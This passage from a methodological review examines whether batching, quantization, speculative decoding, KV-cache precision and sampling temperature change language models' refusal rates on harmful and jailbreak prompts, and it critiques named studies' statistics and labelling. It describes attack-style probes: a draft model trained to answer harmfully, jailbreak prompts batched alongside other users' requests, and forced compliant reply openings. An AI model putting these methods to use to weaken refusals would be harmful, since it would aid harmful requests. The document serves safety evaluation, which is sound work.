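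Kadadekar's most convincing evidence came from a draft model he trained to produce harmful answers, which cut the draft's own refusal rate on AdvBench prompts from 93% to 2%. The large model's 4,006 answers were byte-for-byte identical to those with the normal draft, and a 4-bit draft gave the same result. Identical answers cannot contain flips, so the comparison needs no margin or labelling method. The answers would also be identical if the server had failed to load the new draft, but a tester can rule this out by confirming that the share of accepted tokens has changed. The evidence covers strict and typical acceptance at temperature zero in one version of vLLM, and Kadadekar makes no claim about random sampling.

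### Equal averages and opposite changes

An equivalence test measures the average change in refusal rate, so opposite changes can cancel, as they can in McNemar's test. If a new setup loses 15 refusals about explosives and gains 15 about lock-picking in a set of 1,000 prompts, the 90% interval for the change is ±0.9 points, and the setup passes a one-point equivalence test. Among Singh's 145 comparisons with exactly equal scores, half had a flip rate above 7%.

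One remedy is to require equivalence in every category of request. Like the two non-inferiority tests, this needs no correction for false passes because every test must pass, but it gives a sound setup more chances to fail. With five categories and 80% power in each, a sound setup would pass all five only about a third of the time. For 80% power overall at a flip rate of 3% and a one-point margin, each category needs about 4,000 prompts, or 20,000 in total.

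An easier remedy is to report an upper limit on the flip rate beside the interval for the shift. If 30 of 1,000 prompts flip, the 95% upper limit is about 4%, so at most that share of similar requests would change label in either direction. In Kadadekar's test of typical acceptance, the corresponding limit is 1%, so there can be few changes in opposite directions. This method works for greedy decoding and, less precisely, for shared random numbers. When answers are sampled independently, chance may cause most flips, so the tester has to compare the flip rate with null runs of both conditions.

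## What paired tests have found about batching, quantization and temperature

In Kadadekar's tests, batching a request shifted safety labels by less than one percentage point, while converting to 4 bits lowered some models' refusal rates by more than 50 percentage points. Other 4-bit conversions changed almost nothing, and one in a separate study by Ege Kaya made a model refuse more. Temperature changes many individual answers but has no consistent effect on the average.

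### Batch size

Kadadekar's first batching study collected 31,410 labelled answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, all at temperature zero. Safety labels seemed to change more often than capability labels until a hand review cut their flip rate to about 0.16%. Before that review, but after a correction for unusual characters, 26 changes went in the unsafe direction and 18 in the safe direction. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The study shows that batching changes individual answers, but not that it changes the overall rate of unsafe answers. *Technical Report 138 v2*, which revises the study, points out that some of the rows do not test batching, because one phase varied server load and quantization level.

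Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models at six batch sizes from 1 to 32. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) lists the safety prompts as 100 AdvBench requests, 120 jailbreaks, 200 questions about bias and 50 about truthfulness, so fewer than half test whether a model refuses a harmful request. Relative to batch size 1, safety labels changed in 0.75% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.80%, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio was 1.36 for the first seven models and 0.78 for the next eight, so the first study's finding that safety answers changed more often than capability answers did not generalise. These figures exclude three larger models, with 7.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, that were tested separately.

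The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% for TinyLlama 1.1B to 2.39% for Phi-2. A model can have a low share because it rarely refuses, not because it refuses reliably. SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, refused only 25 prompts at batch size 1, so few refusals could change. The type of safety training did not predict the share of labels that changed (p = 0.94), but 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

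The best predictor of label flips was how often a model's text changed between batch sizes (correlation 0.909, 95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). Part of this correlation is built in, because a label based on text patterns can flip only where the text has changed. The result is still useful, because a tester can compare texts automatically and label outputs only for models whose answers change often.

Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way, a net rise in refusals of about 0.2 points. The report gives a p-value of 0.000001, calculated as if all 240 flips were independent. But each prompt enters five comparisons per model, and all five use the same answer from batch size 1. If that answer differs from the other five, it produces five flips in the same direction. In the extreme case where flips always come in fives, the 240 flips amount to about 48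 independent ones, and the p-value rises to about 0.03. The direction is probably real for these models and prompts, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

### Mixed batches and pooled flips

An attacker on a shared server might send many jailbreak prompts to try to weaken the model's refusals to other users. To test this, Kadadekar had three small models answer 468 safety prompts alone and in batches of eight. The other seven prompts in each batch were harmless requests, jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or requests that models usually refuse. He reported no aggregate effect, with a minimum detectable shift of 4.7 points, but 28 of 31 flips went in the unsafe direction and one condition gave p = 0.006. The null result and the small p-value seem to contradict each other, because McNemar's exact test is itself a binomial test on the direction of flips.

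The counts in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) show how both can be correct. Each cell gives the numbers of safe answers lost and gained when the model processed prompts in a batch instead of one at a time.

| Neighbours | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | All three | Exact p for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 8 / 1 | 0.039 |
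| Jailbreaks | 1 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 0.021 |
| Mixed | 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 11 / 1 | 0.006 |
| Usually refused | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 8 / 3 | 0.227 |

When each model was tested separately, none of the twelve tests was significant. Eleven had five flips or fewer, too few for the exact test to reach significance, and the twelfth had six, split 5 to 1. The same test gave a p-value of 0.006 when applied to all three models' flips together.

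The 4.7-point figure matches a formula that ignores the pairing and treats the 1,404 answers per condition as separate samples. With 12 flips in 1,404 pairs, a paired test can detect a shift of about 0.7 points. The mixed condition had ten fewer safe answers, a loss of 0.7 points (95% interval about 0.2 to 1.2). The pooled data therefore suggest a small loss, well inside the report's three-point equivalence margin, so "no aggregate effect" is the wrong description.

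There are good reasons to doubt even this small loss. Banterhearts Research Lab retracted a first version of the report, which had called the result a clean null, and added the direction tests only after noticing the imbalance. With Holm's correction for four tests, only the mixed condition remains significant. (The report counts the jailbreak condition as well, but its p-value of 0.021 is above the threshold of 0.0167.)

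Another problem with the figure of 28 out of 31 is that it combines three conditions that share the same prompts and solo answers, and leaves out the fourth, where the imbalance was smallest. If the flips were independent, a split of 28 to 3 would have a p-value of about 0.000005. But a prompt that a model refuses alone and answers in a batch under all three conditions is counted three times. The 31 flips could come from as few as 14 combinations of model and prompt, 12 that lost a safe answer and 2 that gained one, which would give a p-value of 0.013. The three models also answered the same prompts, so their flips may be related. A sounder analysis would average each prompt's differences over all models and conditions, then bootstrap whole prompts.

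If the imbalance is real, it comes from batching rather than from the other prompts in the batch, because comparisons between two batched conditions gave 14 flips in the unsafe direction and 12 in the safe direction. The report suggests that these models have more prompts they barely refuse than prompts they barely answer, so small disturbances remove more refusals than they add. If so, the opposite imbalance in the 15-model study would mean that the balance of borderline prompts varies between models.

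Two weaknesses affect all of this study's results. Server logs confirmed that a prompt shared a batch with its intended neighbours in only 22.1% of the observations checked, which would dilute any real effect. The labels are also doubtful. Kadadekar's paper describes a blinded judge model in its appendix, but the detailed report states that no judge ran and every label came from text patterns. *Conclusive Report 134-137* reports that text patterns and judge models agreed poorly in Kadadekar's earlier work, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.147 overall and 0.013 on AdvBench.

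### Quantized weights

Teams that compress a model often check only whether its ordinary answers are still good. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether this check is enough, using 45 compressed versions of six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar compared each version with its 16-bit original or, if that was unavailable, with the most precise version available. In nine versions, a standard measure of answer quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points.

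The losses depended heavily on the format. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers, and its popular Q4_K_M variant uses about 5 bits per weight. By the judge model's labels, no Q4_K_M version changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, while GGUF versions at about 2 bits changed it by up to 16 points. AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round weights to 4 bits, changed it by up to 57 and 51 points respectively.

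The nine losses are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each was measured on 220 prompts, probably the same 100 AdvBench requests and 120 jailbreaks. If so, the smallest loss, 12.3 points, is a net change of 27 prompts, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than about 175 of the 220 prompts had flipped. The 2.7-point change is a net change of six prompts, which would be significant under the exact version of the test only if no prompt had flipped the other way.

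How the answers are labelled affects the size of the losses more than whether they appear. The worst version, a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, lost 68 points on the headline measure, but by the judge's labels no GPTQ version changed by more than 51. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the versions that Kadadekar had flagged as dangerous changed category. It is harder to explain why the AWQ build of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8 points on the quality measure while its refusal rate fell by 62 points. Quantization seldom improves a model, so the AWQ build and the unquantized original may also have differed in software or prompt format.

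Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* reports flip counts, an 8-bit comparison and some human labels. It tests three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. In the free-start test, each model answered 400 jailbreak prompts. The forced-start test used 562 harmful requests. For each request, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and the model continued it. This test measures how easily refusal fails once a reply has begun to comply.

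The 8-bit versions served as a near-null. They changed the label of 3% to 10% of prompts in the forced-start test, but the rate of harmful answers moved by 1.2 points at most, and every interval included zero. The 4-bit versions changed about twice as many labels, and two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions:

- Qwen 2.5 3B gave harmful continuations to 24.2% of the forced-start prompts instead of 18.0%. The flips split 68 to 33, and the 95% interval for the 6.2-point rise runs from 2.8 to 9.8.
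- Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks instead of 45.0%. The flips split 54 to 13, and the interval for the 10.3-point fall runs from 6.2 to 14.0. Its extra refusals of harmless requests show that it had not become better at recognising harm.

Qwen3 4B showed no significant shift in either test. In an earlier trial on 200 other jailbreaks, its 4-bit version had complied 10 points more often, but on the 400 new prompts the difference shrank to 3.8 points. Llama's fall also shrank, from 14.5 points to 10.3. This looks like regression to the mean, so Kaya was right to confirm the effects on prompts that had not been used to find them.

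The size of Qwen 2.5's shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya hand-labelled 800 forced-start answers across the three models, and with those labels Qwen 2.5's increase was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya and the judge disagreed mostly about answers cut off at the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count an answer only if harmful content had appeared, while Kaya counted answers that had clearly begun to deliver it. Kaya was the only human labeller, but the labelling pages did not show which version had written each answer.

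Llama 3.2 3B appears in both quantization studies. The table shows changes in percentage points, so a drop in refusals in the first column should correspond to a rise in compliance in the second.

| 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B | Refusals, Kadadekar | Compliance with jailbreaks, Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 | +1.0 (not significant) |
| GPTQ | −20.9 | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | at most 2.7 either way | +2.5 (not significant) |
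| Default of Apple's MLX software | not tested | −10.3 |

The two studies used different prompts, software and calibration text, any of which could explain the disagreement. Knowing which quantization method a build uses is not enough to predict how it will affect refusals. Kaya also cites an earlier audit of 66 quantized versions, in which no method was consistently the safest.

### Rounding error compared with random noise

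Any disturbance of a model's weights, not just quantization, might change its refusals. To isolate the effect of quantization, Kaya calculated the rounding error *E*, which is the 4-bit weights minus the original weights *W*, and built 16-bit models with other errors of the same size. Three had the real errors shuffled within small groups of weights, three had random noise, and one, the mirror, had weights *W* − *E* instead of *W* + *E*.

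On Qwen 2.5's forced-start test, the six random versions changed the rate of harmful answers by an average of +0.4 points, compared with +6.2 for real quantization. On Llama's jailbreak test, they averaged −1.1, compared with −10.3. The mirror versions shifted the rate in the opposite direction from real quantization, by −3.0 points on Qwen and +3.7 on Llama, though neither shift was significant alone. Halving or doubling *E* roughly halved or doubled the shift. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific pattern of rounding error, not only on its size.

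That conclusion is sound, but it leaves open whether quantization does more than noise of similar size. The random versions averaged near zero, but individually they moved much further, from −7.3 to +6.5 points for Llama. Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors. If we treat the six random versions as a sample of such disturbances, a shift as far from their average as Llama's has a p-value of about 0.15, and one as far as Qwen's about 0.05. The reversal in the mirror version does not help, because a random error that reduced compliance would probably also increase it when reversed. Testing more random versions would answer the question better than testing more prompts.

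The half-size error barely changed the probabilities that Llama assigned to ordinary text, yet the model's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. This supports Kadadekar's warning that a quality check can miss a change in refusals, although here the model refused more.

Quantizing the key-value cache gives similarly uneven results. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. At one low-precision setting, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its original refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, worsened by only 3%. The 15.2% does not account for any prompts the model newly refused, so the net fall in refusals could be smaller. The precision at which refusals began to collapse also differed by four bits between model families. By contrast, *Technical Report 149* describes a paired comparison of 16-bit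 and 8-bit caches in three small models that found no significant change using McNemar's test.

### Temperature

A model that nearly always refuses should comply more often at higher temperatures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7, averaging over five random seeds. Every Llama-based model had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, but Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference. Larsen, however, found the least compliance at temperature 1.0.

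The studies disagree partly because they count different things. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) started from prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding and drew ten random answers to each. It counted only coherent non-refusals, which avoids mistaking garbled text for help. Fewer of the prompts were still refused as the temperature rose. Because the test starts from refused prompts, it cannot show whether the overall refusal rate fell, but it does apply to a user who can retry.

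*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered nine models from six families at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 answers. With 4-bit weights, the share of successful attacks stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that quantization is harmless in general. The clear exception was SmolLM3 3B, the weakest model at the start, where successful attacks rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. That rise would be significant even with only 200 separate prompts.

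Temperature mainly affected individual decisions. In the most vulnerable models, the flip rate reached 53% at temperature 1.0, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal conclude that sampling is a larger risk than quantization, but they compare a flip rate for temperature, much of which may be sampling noise, with a net shift for quantization.

Kaya's sampled runs provide the missing baseline for quantization. At temperature 0.7, two runs of the original Llama 3.2 3B gave different labels on 18.9% of forced-start prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit version differed on 19.4%. The 0.5-point difference has an interval from −3.2 to +4.1, so in this test the 4-bit version behaved much like another sample from the original.

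### Why interactions need more data

A team that quantizes its model and also raises the temperature needs to know whether the combined effect is larger than the sum of the two. Kadadekar's early recommendations assumed that the effects of quantization and server load simply add up, an assumption that *Conclusive Report 134-137* calls unvalidated because none of the underlying studies had tested combinations. A factorial design tests every combination. With two precisions and two temperatures, the interaction is

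*I* = (*p*₄,ₕ − *p*₁₆,ₕ) − (*p*₄,₀ − *p*₁₆,₀),

where *p* is a refusal rate, the first subscript gives the number of bits, and *h* and 0 stand for high and zero temperature. The main effect of quantization is the average of the two differences in brackets, while the interaction is one minus the other. If both differences have variance *V* and are independent, their average has variance *V*/2 and the gap between them has variance 2*V*. An interaction therefore needs four times as many prompts as a main effect of the same size. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, and one half the size needs sixteen times as many.

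If 10% of prompts flip between the two precisions at each temperature, and each prompt gets one answer in each of the four conditions, detecting a two-point main effect with 80% power takes about 980 prompts. Detecting a two-point interaction takes about 3,900 prompts, and a one-point interaction about 15,700. Prasad and Pal collected about 2,000 answers per combination. Even if every answer came from a different prompt, the 95% interval for one such interaction would extend about two points either way at that flip rate.

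One study found that the effects of quantization and temperature mostly overlapped. Its index of compound damage ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where negative values mean that the two changes together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. This is plausible because once one change has removed a refusal, the other cannot remove it again. The result is good evidence against large extra harm from combining the changes across models in general, but not against a one-point interaction in a particular model.

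The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and either change alone raises this to 10%. Adding percentage points predicts 15% for both changes together, while multiplying the odds predicts 19%. An observed rate of 17% would then be a positive interaction in percentage points but a negative one in odds. Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating the number of harmful answers, but the tester should fix the scale before seeing the data.

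### Hosted services and larger models

A comparison of API providers tests many differences at once, and people outside the providers often don't know what all of them are. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used two open models through the provider Together. Its records include the temperature and length limit, but not the model revision, quantization or hardware. The test program set no seed and left several sampling settings at the provider's defaults. It also added an instruction to Qwen's system prompt that switches off extended reasoning, even in the condition meant to have no safety prompt. Someone repeating the test through another provider could not tell whether a difference came from precision, defaults or the added instruction. A tester can reduce this ambiguity by fixing every setting the service accepts, saving the exact text sent and comparing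 each provider with itself on the same day.

Tests of frontier models often compare different models rather than different serving conditions. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 18 models on 141 biological research prompts, with five answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7. That design can rank models by how often they refuse, but studying a serving change would require running one model under two conditions.

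The evidence on serving changes comes mostly from small open models. The largest model Kaya tested had 4 billion parameters. *Conclusive Report 138-143*, which combines 306,996 samples from Kadadekar's research programme, covers models of up to 14.8 billion parameters, all run at temperature zero. Most of the batching results come from this programme and reuse the same prompts and text patterns, so a fault in either could affect several studies at once. Kadadekar's finding that speculative decoding produced very few flips has the same limitation.

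The table lists effect sizes and the test designs that produced them. A positive shift means more refusals or safe answers, unless the cell refers to harmful answers or compliance.

| Source and change | Models and prompts | Labels | Shift in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar, batch size | 3 models, 1–3B | Text patterns, one reviewer | No clear shift; 0.16% of labels changed | 26 flips against 18, p ≈ 0.29 |
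| Kadadekar, batch size | 15 models, 470 safety prompts | Text patterns | About +0.2 | 159 flips against 81; p ≈ 0.03 if flips come in fives |
| Kadadekar, mixed neighbours | 3 models, 468 safety prompts | Text patterns | −0.7 | 95% interval −1.2 to −0.2; test chosen after the data |
| Kadadekar, Q4_K_M | 6 models, probably 220 prompts | Judge model | At most 2.7 either way | Net change of six prompts at most |
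| Kadadekar, AWQ and GPTQ | 11 versions, probably 220 prompts | Judge model | Changes of up to 57 | Largest changes far beyond chance |
| Kaya, 4-bit Qwen 2.5 3B | 562 forced starts | Judge model | Harmful answers +6.2 | 2.8 to 9.8; +19.4 by human labels |
| Kaya, 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 400 jailbreaks | Judge model | Compliance −10.3 | −14.0 to −6.2 |
| Prasad and Pal, 4-bit weights | 9 models, about 2,000 answers per setup | Six judge models | Successful attacks +17.5 in the worst model | Same or lower in 7 of 9 models |
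| Prasad and Pal, temperature | Same | Same | Modest average change | Flip rate up to 53% |
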